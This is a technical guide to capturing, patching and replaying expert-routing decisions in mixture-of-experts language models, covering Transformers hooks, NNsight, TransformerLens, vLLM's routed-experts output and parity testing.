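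Hooks also work during generation, since they don't trigger the penalty. The code above would then overwrite each entry on every pass, so it needs to append to a list instead. The router inputs take up most of the space. In 16-bit precision, they take about 197 kilobytes per token across the 48 layers, or 197 gigabytes for a million tokens. The expert indices for the same million tokens fit in 384 megabytes at one byte each.

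*routing_capture.py*, a script that JulianHJR uploaded to Hugging Face, shows how a hook can return the right experts but possibly wrong weights. The script attaches a hook to the same module, takes the first output if there are several, picks the top eight values and applies a softmax to them. In a comment, JulianHJR calls the resulting gate weights an approximation, on the grounds that the script takes the softmax over all experts first. The code actually picks the top eight first, which gives Qwen3's renormalised weights, up to rounding, if the values are raw logits. If they are probabilities, the script applies a second softmax, which in the four-expert example with logits 2, 1, 0 and −1 would give the two chosen experts weights of 0.60 and 0.40 instead of 0.73 and 0.27. The chosen experts are correct either way, and JulianHJR advises using only those.

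A hook can read only a module's inputs and outputs. In Hugging Face's Qwen3-MoE code, one module holds all 128 experts of a layer, so a hook on it gets the weighted sum $y$ but not the output of any single expert. A hook also can't read the selection scores in a DeepSeek-style router if the router adds the bias inside its own function and doesn't return the sum. A researcher can recompute these scores from the logits and the stored bias, but they will be wrong if the researcher has misread the selection rule. Comparing the experts selected by the recomputed scores with the indices the router returned will expose many such mistakes.

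Hooks can also fail to run. Hugging Face tells users to call a model as `model(...)`, not `model.forward(...)`, because calling `forward` directly silently skips the steps that PyTorch runs before and after a module. Those steps include hooks, and the same applies to submodules such as the router.

### Tracing with NNsight

Experiments with many hooks need a lot of bookkeeping. Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024), in *NNsight and NDIF*, present a library, NNsight, in which the researcher reads and changes values inside a block of ordinary Python:

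```python
with model.trace("The truth is the"):
    gate_out = model.model.layers[5].mlp.gate.output.save()
```

NNsight defers the line inside the block. It turns the block into a graph of operations, inserts them at the right places in the forward pass, and then runs the pass. `.save()` keeps a value after the pass has ended.

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues show the same experiment in both styles. Setting three neurons in one layer of Llama 3.1 8B to 10 at the last token of the prompt above makes the model invert the meaning of its answer, for example by writing "lie" instead of "truth". The hook version takes six lines and the NNsight version takes three. Anything a researcher can write with hooks can also go into a trace, but a change cannot depend on values the model computes later in the same pass. For example, a researcher could feed layer 5's gate weights into layer 10, but not layer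 10's into layer 5.

NNsight can also send the experiment to NDIF, a shared service that keeps large models loaded. This is useful for MoE models, which need memory for all their experts. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues surveyed 184 interpretability papers and found that 60.6% of those published since February 2023 still studied models that scored below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. They suspect this is partly because large models are hard to run.

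Used this way, a trace reaches the same module boundaries as a hook. NNsight's source tracing goes further. It takes the source code of a module's forward function, wraps the function calls inside it, and runs the wrapped version in place of the original. The arguments and result of each call are then available in the trace. Take a router with these two lines:

```
affinity = sigmoid(logits)
experts  = top_k(affinity + bias, k)
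```

If the router returns only `experts` and the gate weights, a hook can't read `affinity + bias`. Because this sum is passed to `top_k`, source tracing can record the selection scores that the layer ranks, and the researcher doesn't have to reconstruct them.

Source tracing does not change the file on disk, but the model runs an altered copy of the function, so the method is close to patching. It also depends on how the function is written. Dumas (2025) used it in *nnterp* to read attention probabilities and warns that a new Transformers release can break this access by renaming a variable.

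Fused kernels also limit tracing. Flash Attention, a fast routine for attention, does the whole computation in one GPU program, so NNsight has no intermediate call to wrap. To read the attention probabilities, Dumas has to switch the model to a slower implementation that computes them as a separate step. The two implementations round differently, so the model's values differ slightly from those the fast code would have produced, and a token with a very small selection margin could go to a different expert.

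### Common names and checks on loading

The path to a layer differs between model families. It is `model.transformer.h` in GPT-2 and `model.model.layers` in Llama, so code written for one fails on the other. TransformerLens, an older library, reimplements each architecture under common names. Dumas built nnterp to provide common names while still running Hugging Face's code. It is a thin layer over NNsight that renames the modules, so that `model.layers_output[5]` refers to the output of layer 5 in every supported family. The tested models include several mixture-of-experts models, among them Mixtral, Qwen3-MoE and gpt-oss, although support for attention probabilities in gpt-oss was unfinished when the nnterp paper appeared in November 2025.

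nnterp runs four checks when it loads a model. It confirms that module outputs have the expected shapes and that attention probabilities sum to one for each token. It changes an internal value and confirms that the model's output changes, which shows that the access point is connected to the computation. It also skips layers and checks that causality still holds, meaning that later tokens don't affect earlier ones.

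Dumas describes these as sanity checks, not proof of correctness. None of them tests a router. The PhiMoE model with 32 random routers could have passed all four, since random routers still produce tensors of the right shape and don't affect whether attention sums to one. The checks also don't compare the model's outputs with a reference; that requires a separate parity test.

As of that paper, nnterp had no common name for router logits, and Dumas listed them as future work. Users can still reach the router, because nnterp keeps the original module names alongside the new ones, but they have to look up the path for each model family and work out what the router returns.

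### The change in Transformers 4.54

Even a correct path can give the wrong values after a library update. Before version 4.54 of Transformers, a layer in Qwen or Llama returned a tuple, a Python container whose first item was the tensor of residual-stream vectors. From 4.54 on, the layer returns the tensor itself. Researchers had long written `output[0]` to take the tensor out of the tuple. On a tensor, the same expression raises no error but selects the first text in the batch. Dumas reports that the change caused silent bugs in many interpretability experiments, but does not name any of them.

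A small example shows what happens:

```python
h = torch.randn(2, 5, 8)  # 2 texts, 5 tokens, 8 numbers per token
old = (h,)                # layer output before 4.54
new = h                   # layer output from 4.54 on

old[0].shape              # (2, 5, 8)  both texts
new[0].shape              # (5, 8)     the first text only

old[0][:, -1].shape       # (2, 8)     last token of each text
new[0][:, -1].shape       # (5,)       last number of each token
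```

None of these lines raises an error. In the last pair, the researcher wants the vector for the final token of each text, but under the new format the expression returns one coordinate from each of the five tokens in the first text. If the next step takes an average or a norm, the result is a single number that looks equally plausible in both cases.

Interventions can go wrong in the same way. NNsight's quick-start guide sets a GPT-2 layer's output to zero with `output[0][:] = 0`. This clears the whole batch if the layer returns a tuple, but only the first text if it returns a bare tensor, in which case an experiment on a large batch would find almost no effect. The two results are identical for a batch of one, so a test needs at least two texts to catch the fault.

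Dumas reports that nnterp's checks caught the change on the day of the release. nnterp's accessors also return the tensor whichever format the layer uses. The hook in JulianHJR's script does something similar for the router by testing whether the output is a tuple before taking the first item. This test is useful because, according to the script's notes, the Qwen3 router returns a single tensor of logits, whereas in Hugging Face's newer file it returns three values. The test wouldn't catch a new release that put probabilities where the logits used to be, because the type and shape would stay the same and the script would run as before.

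## Patching or rewriting the forward pass

Hooks and traces can expose only the values that pass between modules or function calls. Source tracing can often read the selection scores inside a DeepSeek-style router, but not when a fused kernel scores and ranks the experts in one GPU program, as llama.cpp's does.

Changing a value partway through the forward pass is harder than reading it. Suppose a researcher wants to raise one expert's selection score by 0.1 without changing the formula for its gate weight. A hook on the router runs only after the router has selected its experts. The hook could redo the selection from the returned scores, but it would need its own copy of the selection and weighting rules, and a mistake in that copy would change the model. It is cleaner to edit the selection rule in the router directly.

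A researcher can modify the forward pass by replacing one class or method, editing a copy of the whole modelling file, or writing a new implementation of the architecture. Replacing more code lets the researcher change more, but it also leaves them more code to keep consistent with the original.

### Replacing one class

Python programs can swap one function or class for another while they run. According to *Adding a new model (and performance monkey patches)*, from the manual for the training library lmms-engine, a program can apply a patch before or after it builds the model. A late patch, such as a new `forward` function on each router of a loaded model, affects only that model. The routers keep their original class, so output flags, which find routers by class, should still work. An early patch replaces the class and can give a module a different structure before the program loads the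 weights.

Transformers has an interface for replacing a model's classes before the model is loaded, described in Hugging Face's *Monkey patching (experimental feature)*. The researcher writes a subclass of, for example, `Qwen3MoeTopKRouter`, registers it under the original class's name with `register_patch_mapping`, and loads the model with `from_pretrained`. Printing `type(model.model.layers[0].mlp.gate)` shows whether the patch took effect. Hugging Face calls the interface a last resort and prefers its separate interfaces for attention, experts and GPU kernels where those are enough, but none of them is specifically for routers.

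A registered patch applies to every model the program loads afterwards, until someone calls `clear_patch_mapping`. This can invalidate a parity test. If the researcher loads a second copy of the model as the original, that copy will also have the patch, and the two will agree even if the patch is wrong.

The interface also accepts patterns in place of exact class names, which is risky. In BERT, the pattern `.*Attention` matches both the inner attention modules and the outer module that contains one of them, and replacing them all breaks the model. With routers, the mistake could be harder to notice. A pattern such as `.*TopKRouter` could apply Qwen3's routing rule to another model family without raising an error, if that family's router used the same attribute names.

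The interface replaces classes without changing the weights, so a router subclass that keeps the original matrix needs nothing more. A class that stores its weights differently also needs a conversion rule. Hugging Face allows patches only to classes in Transformers, so the interface doesn't cover modelling code that a developer ships with the weights, such as Microsoft's code for PhiMoE.

### The recipe for capturing and replaying routing

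Some reinforcement-learning methods generate text in one pass and compute the training update in another, and the second pass has to use the experts chosen in the first. In *Routing Replay for MoEs*, qgallouedec asked Hugging Face for a way to force that choice or, failing that, an example of how to patch a model to do it. Hugging Face supplied the example, which is on the same page as the patching interface.

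The recipe starts with a subclass of Qwen3's router that has one extra attribute, a table of forced experts. If the attribute is empty, the router ranks the experts as usual. If it holds a table, the router instead looks up the current probabilities of the listed experts and renormalises them. A context manager puts a table on every router before a pass and removes them afterwards, even if the pass fails. An output recorder registers the router's third return value, the list of chosen experts, with Transformers so that a caller can request it with `output_selected_experts=True`.

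The earlier layer with the logits 2, 1, 0 and −1 normally chooses experts 1 and 2 and weights them 0.73 and 0.27. Forcing experts 1 and 3 instead makes the weights 0.88 and 0.12. The recipe fixes which experts run but still computes their weights from the current router, so that training can keep adjusting the router. Hugging Face modelled this on Megatron, NVIDIA's training library. NVIDIA's *Design Document* describes Megatron's built-in version, which keeps a separate replay object for each layer's router. One configuration flag turns it on. Researchers can also use replay for inspection, by editing the residual stream and seeing what happens when the same experts run as before.

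The recipe's example builds the model from a configuration alone, so its weights are random, and a researcher has to load trained weights with `from_pretrained` instead. The recipe also adds the recorder to a dictionary called `_CAN_RECORD_REGISTRY`. The leading underscore marks the dictionary as internal by Python convention, so a later release may change it without notice.

The context manager checks that there is one table per router, but not that each table has one row per token. PyTorch's lookup function accepts a table that is too short. If the experts run in a loop like the one in another example on the page, tokens past the end of the table get no output from any expert, and the program reports no error. Checking that the row and token counts match before the pass prevents this.

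The recipe's router also applies the softmax and stores the result as `router_logits`, so it returns probabilities under that name. If the original class returns raw logits, the patched model will route tokens identically but return different values when the output flag is set. Multiplying the router's input by its weight matrix and comparing the product with the returned values, before and after patching, shows whether each version returns logits or probabilities.

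### Editing a copy of the modelling file

A researcher can also copy a model's whole modelling file, add a line that saves the selection scores, and load the weights into the edited class. This lets the researcher change any step, and anyone can read the edit in context. However, the copy doesn't receive the fixes that Hugging Face later makes to the original.

An edited copy of a model file can quickly miss later fixes. According to Releasebot's *transformers Updates & Release Notes* (2026), version 5.21.0 of Transformers, released on 26 October 2026, fixed a fault in how Qwen4-Exp's indexer kept its position history in line with its cached keys. A copy of the older file would probably still have the fault. The same release also stopped vLLM from loading some custom model code, and Hugging Face published a repair three days later. An edited copy still imports other parts of the library,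 so it is safest to pin the version of Transformers as well.

The training framework VeOmni uses a script to generate an edited modelling file, along with a list of every line that differs from Hugging Face's version. VeOmni's *Modeling Code Generation* rejects patching at run time as "hard to debug, order-dependent", since the result can depend on which patch the program applies first. The drawback of VeOmni's approach is that it supports few versions of Transformers. VeOmni's *Transformers v5 MoE Weight Loading* lists only 5.9.0, whereas Hugging Face released 5.22.0 on 29 October 2026.

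A frozen copy with a list of changes works well for a published experiment, because readers can check a few changed lines instead of a whole file, but it is a poor basis for a tool that has to keep up with new models.

### Reimplementing the architecture

TransformerLens, which Neel Nanda created, went furthest in replacing models' original code. It loaded the weights of many different models into a single implementation of the transformer, the class `HookedTransformer`. According to the library's older documentation, this was meant to let researchers run an experiment written for one model on another by changing the model's name. The code was hard to read, according to the same documentation, because one implementation had to cover many slightly different architectures.

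*TransformerLens 3.0* (Larson, 2026) deprecated this approach. Larson, the library's main maintainer, calls adding new models the biggest problem of the first two versions. Each new architecture took a lot of work to fit into the shared implementation, support lagged behind the field, and any difference from Hugging Face's version was "a latent source of bugs". Version 2.0 supported about two dozen model families. Keeping up has not become easier since. The October 2026 releases of Transformers added two new MoE language models, Flint and Mistral Large 4, within three days.

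Version 3.0, released in April 2026, introduced `TransformerBridge`, which runs Hugging Face's own model and adds common names and hook points. Each architecture needs only a short adapter class that maps Hugging Face's modules to the common names. Version 3.0 supports 48 architectures and about 9,000 models, although the maintainers have not verified every model end to end.

The old system, `HookedTransformer`, will stay in the library until the next major version, and TransformerLens' *Contributing* warns developers that differences between the old and new systems have been "a steady source of bugs". The maintainers have also switched off `HookedTransformer`'s acceptance tests, which check whole models, because of a fault in the test setup, so changes to the old code are largely untested at that level.

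Wrapping the original model may not expose its routing variables. TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Model Structure* lists no routing variables among its hook points. TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.generalized_components.moe module* describes a hook for router scores on MoE layers that return those scores with their output. Qwen3's MoE block discards them, so this hook may have nothing to record there. Changes to the Transformers library also affect the wrapper. In the code repository, TransformerLens' *A library for mechanistic interpretability of GPT-style language models*, a developer notes that supporting Transformers v5 meant expecting router scores in a compact format, with columns only for the chosen experts. Code written for one column per expert would need changing.

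### The case for reimplementing

`HookedTransformer`'s developers wrote every step of its forward pass, so they could put a hook point between any two steps. They could also start a forward pass in the middle, from a saved residual stream, which saves time when an experiment changes only the later layers. `TransformerBridge` can't start partway through. According to TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.bridge module*, Hugging Face's code controls the loop over layers, and skipping the earlier ones would mean patching that code in ways that could break with each release.

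`HookedTransformer` also simplified the weights as it loaded them. The last step of $\mathrm{Norm}$ multiplies each entry of the vector by a learned number, and these numbers form a vector $\gamma$. With RMSNorm, the kind of normalisation Qwen3 uses, the router logits are

$$s = W\left(\gamma \odot \frac{h'}{r}\right) = W'\,\frac{h'}{r}, \qquad W'_{ij} = W_{ij}\,\gamma_j,$$

where $r$ is the root mean square of the entries of $h'$ (with a tiny constant added for stability) and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Folding $\gamma$ into the matrix leaves the function unchanged apart from rounding.

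The folded matrix makes the routing easier to analyse. Since $r$ is positive and the same for every expert, Qwen3's router ranks expert $i$ above expert $j$ exactly when

$$(W'_i - W'_j)\cdot h' > 0.$$

Because $h'$ is a running total, a researcher can split this difference into separate contributions from the embedding and from everything added to the stream since. Direct logit attribution, a common interpretability method, splits the model's output logits in much the same way. TransformerLens recommends simplified weights for this method, which `TransformerBridge` produces only if the user calls `enable_compatibility_mode()`.

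This is a weaker argument for reimplementation than it looks, because a researcher can compute $W'$ once from the raw weights, use it in the analysis, and leave the running model unchanged. Running the model on simplified weights changes the rounding, which can change which experts the router chooses, and TransformerLens' *Special Cases* advises against doing so for MoE models. The stronger reasons to reimplement are control over the layer loop and access to every step, which matter most in a long study of one small model. For studying routing in a large, recent model, replacing the router class usually gives enough access, with far less code to check.

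### Experts backends

Hugging Face's *Experts backends* lists six routines, including the loop over experts and its two batched alternatives. The routines differ in how much of the computation they combine.

| Backend | How the experts run | What a researcher can reach |
|---|---|---|
| `eager` | A loop over the chosen experts, each with its own tokens | Each expert's output, inside the loop |
| `batched_mm` | Copies of the chosen experts' weights for every token, multiplied in one batch | One output row per pair of token and expert |
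| `grouped_mm` | Tokens sorted by expert, then one grouped multiplication | The same rows, in order of expert |
| `deepgemm` | Like `grouped_mm`, with external GPU routines | Only what enters and leaves those routines |
| `sonicmoe` | Sorting, both projections and the activation, fused into a set of kernels | Little between the router and the finished expert outputs |
| `deepgemm_megamoe` | The experts and the exchange of data between GPUs, fused into one kernel | The kernel's inputs and its combined output |

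The router picks the experts before the backend runs them, so a hook on the router works with every backend. But the fast backends hide each expert's outputs and internal values.

`eager` is the best choice for inspection because it needs no special GPU and handles each expert separately. Researchers can select it when loading the model or switch to it later with `model.set_experts_implementation("eager")`. It is slower than `grouped_mm`, and PyTorch can't compile it into a single graph because the data determines which experts run. `batched_mm` also keeps the outputs separate, but it uses a lot of memory. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, eight experts' weights take up about 75 megabytes in 16-bit precision, so copying them for each token of a 1,000-token prompt would take about 75 gigabytes in a single layer if all the copies existed at once.

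`eager` also avoids a change of backend during generation. On a GPU, a model set to `grouped_mm` uses that backend for the prompt but automatically switches to `batched_mm` for the new tokens. Routing recorded during generation therefore comes from slightly different arithmetic than routing recorded in one later pass over the same text, and the two could select different experts when the router's scores are close.

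Even with `eager`, a hook on the experts' shared module captures only the weighted sum of their outputs. Source tracing or a patch can expose each expert's output separately. Hugging Face's page on patching has a full example for Qwen2-MoE that gives each expert its own module and includes a conversion rule for loading the weights into the new layout. A researcher can then attach an ordinary hook to each expert.

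Each of these hooks receives only the rows for its expert's tokens. The example orders these rows by how highly the router ranked the expert for each token, rather than by position in the text. If the router ranked an expert first for token 9 and second for token 4, token 9's row comes first. Mapping the rows back to the text requires the router's table of chosen experts.

### A patch that records the selection

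The following patch records the selection scores, chosen experts and gate weights in Qwen3-30B-A3B. The patched router does the same calculation as the one in Hugging Face's recipe, but without the replay. The code omits the imports.

```python
class RecordingRouter(Qwen3MoeTopKRouter):
    log = None

    def forward(self, hidden_states):
        x = hidden_states.reshape(-1, self.hidden_dim)
        logits = F.linear(x, self.weight)
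        scores = logits.float().softmax(dim=-1)         # T × 128
        top, experts = scores.topk(self.top_k, dim=-1)  # T × 8
        weights = top
        if self.norm_topk_prob:
            weights = top / top.sum(dim=-1, keepdim=True)
        if self.log is not None:
            saved = (scores, experts, weights)
            self.log.append([t.detach().cpu() for t in saved])
        return scores, weights, experts

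register_patch_mapping({"Qwen3MoeTopKRouter": RecordingRouter})
model = AutoModelForCausalLM.from_pretrained(
    "Qwen/Qwen3-30B-A3B", dtype="bfloat16",
    experts_implementation="eager")
clear_patch_mapping()

routers = [m for m in model.modules()
           if isinstance(m, RecordingRouter)]
for router in routers:
    router.log = []
with torch.no_grad():
    model(**batch)

scores, experts, weights = routers[5].log[0]
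best = scores.topk(9, dim=-1).values
margin = best[:, 7] - best[:, 8]
```

`log` starts as `None`, so the routers save nothing until the researcher gives each one an empty list. During generation, every forward pass adds an entry. The last two lines compute each token's selection margin at layer 5, which is the gap between the eighth and ninth highest probabilities. The code calls `clear_patch_mapping` right after loading the model so that a second model loaded for comparison is unpatched.

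The easiest mistake to make in such a patch is to round the gate weights by accident. The recipe's last step converts them to the number format of `router_logits`, which has no effect there because `router_logits` by then holds the 32-bit probabilities. In the patch above, `logits` is still in bfloat16, so converting the weights to its format would round 0.7311 to 0.7305. The model would still produce fluent text, but every MoE layer's output would be slightly off.

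Qwen3's router returns enough for a hook to record all of this too, which makes it a good model to practise on: the patch's log should match what a hook records on an unpatched copy. The patch is more useful for a router that adds a correction bias. With DeepSeek-V3's rule, leaving out groups, normalisation and scaling, the middle of the function becomes:

```python
affinity  = logits.float().sigmoid()
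selection = affinity + self.e_score_correction_bias
experts   = selection.topk(self.top_k, dim=-1).indices
weights   = affinity.gather(-1, experts)
```

`selection` now holds the scores that the layer ranks, and the patch can save it like any other variable. Attribute names differ between model families. If a family ranks its experts in the MoE block instead of the router, the patch needs to replace the block's class.

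The experiment that was awkward with a hook now needs only one more line of code. In the earlier DeepSeek-V3 example, the selection scores were 0.881, 0.570, 0.622 and 0.269, so the layer chose experts 1 and 3. Adding `selection[:, 1] += 0.1` before the ranking raises expert 2's score to 0.670, and the layer chooses experts 1 and 2 instead. Their gate weights still come from the unchanged affinities, so after normalisation they are 0.503 and 0.497.

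### Choosing a method

The least invasive method that reaches the value is usually the best, since it leaves the most original code running.

| Wanted | Least invasive method |
|---|---|
| Scores that the router returns | `output_router_logits=True`, in one pass over the finished text |
| Router input, chosen experts, gate weights | Forward hook on the router |
| Selection scores that stay inside the router | Source tracing, or a patched router where tracing fails |
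| Output of each chosen expert | `eager` with source tracing, or a patch that gives each expert its own module |
| A pass with a forced choice of experts | The replayable router from Hugging Face's recipe |
| Altered selection scores with the original weighting rule | Patched router |
| Router matrix with the normalisation folded in | Arithmetic on the stored weights, with no forward pass |
| The same residual-stream or attention analysis on many architectures | `TransformerBridge` |
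| A pass that starts from a saved stream at a middle layer | Edited copy, or `HookedTransformer` for the models it supports |
| A different order of steps within the model | Edited copy, with the version of Transformers fixed |

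## Recording expert selections in inference engines

Research code such as Transformers becomes impractical for the largest models. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token. At one byte per parameter, the weights alone take up 671 gigabytes. An inference engine can spread the experts over many GPUs and send each token to the GPUs that hold its selected experts, as vLLM does for DeepSeek's models.

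Long answers are another reason to use an engine. A 30,000-token answer normally takes about 30,000 forward passes, one after another, and engines make this practical by processing many requests together. A researcher could generate the text in an engine and then run a single pass over it in research code, but that code would need enough memory for the whole model, and small differences in its arithmetic could send some tokens to different experts. The researcher can be sure which experts ran during generation only by recording them in the engine.

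### Why recording is harder in an engine

The techniques that make an engine fast also make recording harder. Each pass mixes tokens from many requests, so the recorder must work out which row belongs to which request. If several GPUs share the work, one of them may have only part of a request's tokens, or other GPUs' tokens as well. vLLM's code from September 2026 handles four such arrangements and distinguishes them by the number of rows. Some fused kernels choose the experts and run them in a single GPU program, so Python code never has access to the choice.

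Compiled graphs cause the least obvious problem. Launching GPU operations one at a time from Python is slow, so an engine records the sequence of operations once, as a CUDA graph, and replays it in later passes. The graph contains GPU operations and memory addresses but no Python code. Suppose a researcher adds this line to the router:

```python
log.append(experts.clone())
```

Python runs the line while the engine is recording the graph. The copying operation, `clone`, becomes part of the graph, but `append` does not. After a thousand replays, the list has no new entries, and the tensor already in it contains the experts from the latest replay. The program reports no error. This version works:

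```python
buffer[layer, :n].copy_(experts)
```

Here the engine allocates `buffer` at a fixed address before it records the graph. Each replay writes the current expert indices to `buffer`, and code outside the graph can read them after each pass.

Before vLLM could return expert IDs, researchers edited the engine by hand, as the SteerMoE project did. In the forum thread *How to output selected expert IDs of prefilling?*, a user describes saving the IDs inside `select_experts()`, vLLM's function for choosing experts. The edit seemed to capture IDs only for the generated tokens and not for the prompt. The missing IDs appeared when the user set `enforce_eager`, which turns off graph replay and compilation. The thread doesn't establish the cause, but the most likely explanation is that compiled code bypassed the added Python. For a small experiment with a hand edit, `enforce_eager` is still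 the easiest fix, although it slows generation.

### From the router to the returned array

The flag `--enable-return-routed-experts` turns on vLLM's built-in recording. vLLM's *Routed Experts Replay* describes how it works in version 0.21, released in May 2026:

1. Before serving any requests, vLLM allocates a GPU buffer for $L \times N \times k$ expert numbers, where $L$ is the number of MoE layers, $N$ the largest number of tokens in one pass, and $k$ the number of experts per token. Each layer keeps a reference to its own slice.
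2. During a pass, each layer copies the numbers of its chosen experts into its slice as 16-bit integers. If a fused FlashInfer kernel chooses the experts, vLLM gives the kernel the slice and the kernel writes the numbers itself.
3. After the pass, vLLM starts copying the buffer to CPU memory on a separate GPU queue, so the next pass can start without waiting. One step later, it sorts the copied rows into a separate array for each request, by token position.
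4. When a request finishes, vLLM splits its array at the end of the prompt and returns the parts as `prompt_routed_experts` and `routed_experts`.

If several GPUs share each layer's work, each gets a buffer, although vLLM reads only one. If some had no buffer, the GPUs would record different graphs and could deadlock.

Sorting by position also helps with speculative decoding, in which the engine predicts several tokens ahead and then checks them. The router processes the wrong predictions too, but the correct token's row later overwrites theirs at the same position. vLLM cuts off any leftover rows at the end.

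For Qwen3-30B-A3B, a 100-token prompt gives an array of shape 100 × 48 × 8, and a 50-token answer gives one of at most 50 × 48 × 8. The model never processes the last token it generates, so only 149 of the 150 tokens are routed. vLLM's *Routed Experts E2E* is a test script for a later version of vLLM, which returns a single array. The script checks that this array has exactly one row fewer than the number of tokens.

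Each row lists the experts that processed one input token while the model predicted the next token. The experts that helped produce the first token of the answer are therefore in the last row of the prompt array. Researchers studying what the model does just before it writes a particular word need the row for the token just before that word.

### Memory and speed

vLLM gives a memory cost of about 14 MB per GPU for a model with 40 MoE layers, 22 experts per token and up to 8,192 tokens per pass. The figure is right:

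$$40 \times 8{,}192 \times 22 \times 2\ \text{bytes} = 14{,}417{,}920\ \text{bytes}.$$

The same calculation gives only 6.3 MB for Qwen3-30B-A3B.

vLLM also reports that recording lowers throughput by about 2%, mostly because of the copy in each layer. This is the project's own measurement, on random text with 1,024 tokens in and 1,024 out, and the documentation names neither the model nor the GPU. Recording made no difference to the score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. That is what one would expect from a feature that only copies numbers.

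The returned record can be much larger than the GPU buffer. At two bytes per expert number, a 32,000-token answer from Qwen3-30B-A3B comes with about 25 MB of routing data. vLLM's Python interface returns the data as a NumPy array. Its web interface writes the numbers as text in nested lists, which takes more space.

In a long conversation, returning the full record after every turn resends the old rows. SGLang, another widely used engine, has its own routed-experts output and returns only the rows from a given position on if the caller sets `routed_experts_start_len`. vLLM's September code can skip earlier tokens in a similar way with its `token_start` argument.

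### What the record leaves out

vLLM's developers built the feature for routing replay in reinforcement learning. NVIDIA's *Router Replay* describes one such use. NVIDIA's training library NeMo RL sets vLLM's flag and passes the expert numbers on to training.

Replay needs only the chosen experts, so vLLM returns no router logits, selection scores or gate weights. The record can show that a token went to expert 17, but not how much expert 17 contributed to the output or whether it scored only slightly higher than another expert.

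A researcher can recover these values, apart from small rounding differences, by running the finished text through research code that forces the model to use the recorded experts. The replay recipe for Transformers includes a one-line conversion from vLLM's `routed_experts` array. In version 0.21 that array covers only the answer, so the researcher has to prepend the prompt array. The text also has one more token than the record has rows, so the researcher should leave the last token out of the pass.

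Getting selection margins from the engine still requires editing its code by hand, but the fixed-buffer method can record them too. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, saving the top nine scores in 32-bit precision would take 14 MB for 8,192 tokens. If a fused kernel computes the scores internally, the added code has to recompute them from the router logits.

### Missing entries in version 0.21

When a prompt starts with text that the engine has recently processed, vLLM can reuse the stored keys and values and skip those tokens. The router doesn't run on the skipped tokens, so version 0.21 records −1 in place of their expert selections. If 1,000 requests share a 200-token opening, most of them may return −1 for nearly all of those 200 tokens.

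These −1 markers are easy to see in the raw array but can distort the expert counts. In NumPy, index −1 means the last item, so a program that uses expert numbers as indices into a table of counts will add every cached position to expert 127 in a 128-expert model. A sudden preference for the highest-numbered expert in every layer is a strong sign of this mistake. The analyst can remove the −1 entries before counting, or turn off prefix caching to get complete records.

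A request can also lose its whole record. When the engine runs short of memory for keys and values, it may preempt a request: pause it, discard its stored keys and values, and recompute them later. Version 0.21 also discards the routing collected so far, and the resumed request returns `None` with no other warning. Excluding these requests from a study could bias it, because long answers use more memory for longer and are probably preempted more often. Comparing the lengths of requests with and without records would reveal such a bias. Rerunning the missing requests with fewer running at once should fill most of the gaps.

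Load balancing could make the recorded expert numbers misleading. vLLM can keep several "physical" copies of a popular "logical" expert on different GPUs. Version 0.21 saves the numbers after `select_experts()` returns. If that function has already replaced logical numbers with physical ones, a single expert will appear under several numbers. Some may be higher than the model's number of experts, but others could look normal. Turning load balancing off while recording avoids this risk.

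### Changes since version 0.21

The feature has changed a lot in a short time. vLLM's *routed experts capturer* documents an earlier version that used lock files and memory shared between processes. That design couldn't share memory across machines, and its copying made the GPU wait. vLLM replaced it in version 0.21, and the code had changed again by July 2026.

| | Version 0.21 | Code from July and September 2026 |
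|---|---|---|
| Number format in the GPU buffer | 16-bit | 32-bit, which doubles its size |
| Storage on the CPU | One array per request | One slot for every position in the key-value cache |
| Tokens skipped through prefix caching | −1 | Experts recorded when the engine first processed the text |
| Preempted requests | Record lost | Record read out at preemption |
| Splitting one request's tokens across GPUs | Refused | Supported |

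The newer code returns to Python callbacks, but these write to a GPU buffer that vLLM allocates once, so graph replay can keep updating it. vLLM also clones the buffer before copying it to the CPU, because the next pass could otherwise overwrite the rows during the copy. The documentation for 0.21 doesn't mention this safeguard. If the engine can't capture a model's router or fused kernel, the September code stops with an error.

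Reserving a slot for every cache position takes more CPU memory. A model with more than 256 experts needs two bytes to store each expert number. If it has 40 MoE layers and selects 22 experts per token, the slots for a million tokens take up 1.76 GB. vLLM warns that the total can reach several gigabytes.

In the newer design, empty slots contain 0, which is also the number of a real expert. A router can't choose the same expert twice for one token, so a row of eight zeros can't be real. Checking that every row has $k$ different numbers finds these gaps in any model that chooses more than one expert. The check may miss a slot that the engine has reused without writing new routing to it, because the old request's experts would look valid.

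Zeros can also come from dense layers, because the July vLLM code gives every layer a place in the array, even those without a router. Version 0.21 includes only MoE layers. For a model with three dense layers followed by MoE layers, index 5 means layer 5 in the July code but layer 8 in version 0.21, counting from zero. A script written for one version could therefore assign every result to the wrong layer with the other. Comparing the array's second dimension with the model's number of layers shows which numbering applies.

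vLLM's test script would miss some of these faults. vLLM checks that every expert number is within the allowed range, which an array of zeros would pass. An optional second test runs the same prompts twice and compares the sum of all expert numbers for each token. Experts 3 and 10 have the same sum as experts 5 and 8, and putting the layers in the wrong order doesn't change the sum at all. It is more reliable to compare the sets of experts layer by layer, and to compare them with a hook in research code as well as with a second run of the engine.

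Such a comparison is worth repeating after each upgrade. According to its release notes, vLLM *v0.29.0*, from September 2026, made a rewritten model runner the default for all models, although the old one remains for a few cases. This part of the engine launches each forward pass and copies the recorded expert selections to the CPU. A study that uses these records should therefore report the exact vLLM version along with the model and its settings.

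## Testing whether the modified model matches the original

A parity test runs a modified model and the original on the same input and compares their values number by number. Small differences are normal, since two correct programs can round differently. The test is meant to find systematic errors, where the modified code computes something different from the original. These can be as small as rounding errors, so it helps to remove every other source of difference first.

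TransformerLens' *Debugging Numerical Divergence* describes a procedure for developers who add an architecture to the library. Most of the procedure also applies to a patched router.

### Setting up the comparison

Both models should receive the same token IDs, because two tokenizer setups can turn the same text into different tokens. Both should run in 32-bit precision. Converting bfloat16 weights to 32 bits is exact, so this changes the arithmetic but not the weights' values. TransformerLens's guidance for developers is also to use the `eager` version of attention in both models, because faster versions can hide bugs. In an MoE model, the experts backend should be `eager` too.

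Dropout, a training technique that randomly sets some values to zero, has to be off, because even one active dropout step makes every run different. To check for this, the researcher can run the same model twice on the same input. The results should be identical or nearly identical.

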